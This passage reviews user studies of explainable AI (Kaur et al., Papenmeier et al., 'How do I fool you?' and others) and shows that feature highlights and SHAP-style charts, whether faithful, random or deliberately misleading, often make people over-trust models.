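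Highlights can also make readers less critical. *HoT* (2025) tested answers in which a language model had marked the facts it took from the question. People took 47 seconds on average to check these answers, compared with 62 seconds without highlights. They were better at recognising correct answers, but the highlights also tended to make them believe that an answer was right. The language model wrote these highlights itself, so they are not perturbation explanations, but they would look much the same to a reader.

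### Trusting the explanation too much

Experts misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a table of census data and a model that predicted high incomes. Some had SHAP charts, and the others had charts of a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each column. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the predictions jumped at that age.

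Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant looked at the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on the chart for a single prediction meant, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. About two thirds still gave the model a favourable rating for deployment. People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

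The readable model's charts were easier to understand than the SHAP charts, but people over-trusted both, so over-trust is not specific to perturbation explanations. The results still weaken the claim that a short chart of familiar features is easy to understand, since most of these readers knew what "age" meant but didn't understand its score.

Recent experiments also find that feeling informed can make people rely on a system too much. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), greater trust and a stronger sense of understanding partly explained why people given explanations followed wrong advice more often. People who did better on an objective test of which features mattered also made better decisions with the system. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations make people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong.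 *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which, when the system was wrong, people did best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least.

Much of the research cannot detect misplaced trust, because it measures how much people trust a system without checking whether they should. In a 2025 meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, 60 of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and 23 that measured how well people did the task, but only two that measured reliance.

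### Faithful, random and misleading explanations

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested whether people respond differently to faithful and random highlights. They asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or harmless, then to label the same tweets again after seeing a classifier's answers. In each tweet, some people saw highlights on four words that mattered to the classifier, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights. The study used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, and 286 people gave usable responses.

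The last column shows how often people changed a correct label to match the classifier's wrong answer, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust | Felt understanding (1–5) | Followed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.17 |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.06 |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.12 |
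| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.13 |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.09 |

Random highlights lowered people's trust in the 76% classifier and their sense of understanding it, so they noticed something was wrong. For the 97% classifier, people reported the same trust with random highlights as with faithful ones, and felt they understood it almost as well. They may have had little reason to examine the highlights when the answers were correct.

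Faithful highlights also led more people to accept the 97% classifier's errors. This result is uncertain because the classifier made so few errors that each person saw only about one, but it suggests that a faithful explanation can still cause over-trust. For example, a swear word may be the real reason a classifier calls a friendly tweet offensive, and highlighting that word makes the mistake look justified.

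In half of their survey, Kaur and colleagues falsified the explanations by rearranging the column names so that the least important columns appeared as the most important. People shown these explanations were as confident that they were reasonable as people shown the real ones. They were less confident in the model itself, but rated it no less ready for deployment.

Random words and shuffled columns often look odd, so careful readers may notice them. *How do I fool you?* (2019) used explanations that looked acceptable. The researchers showed 41 domain experts either a model for bail decisions or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they trusted the model. Those who saw the model itself found it untrustworthy, but two of the explanations led people to trust it.

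The experts' answers depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations they saw. An explanation can leave out race and still match most of a model's outputs if it uses other features correlated with race. The researchers told the experts how closely each explanation matched the model and warned them that it showed only correlations, but the misleading explanations still worked.

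Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would also accept a false explanation if the highlighted words looked sensible. The bail study suggests that many would, because readers judge an explanation by what they think a good model should use. That judgement helped readers in the newsgroup study reject "Posting" and "Host", but it gives them no reason to doubt a false explanation that lists only sensible words. To detect the error, they would have to change those words in the input and see whether the output changes.
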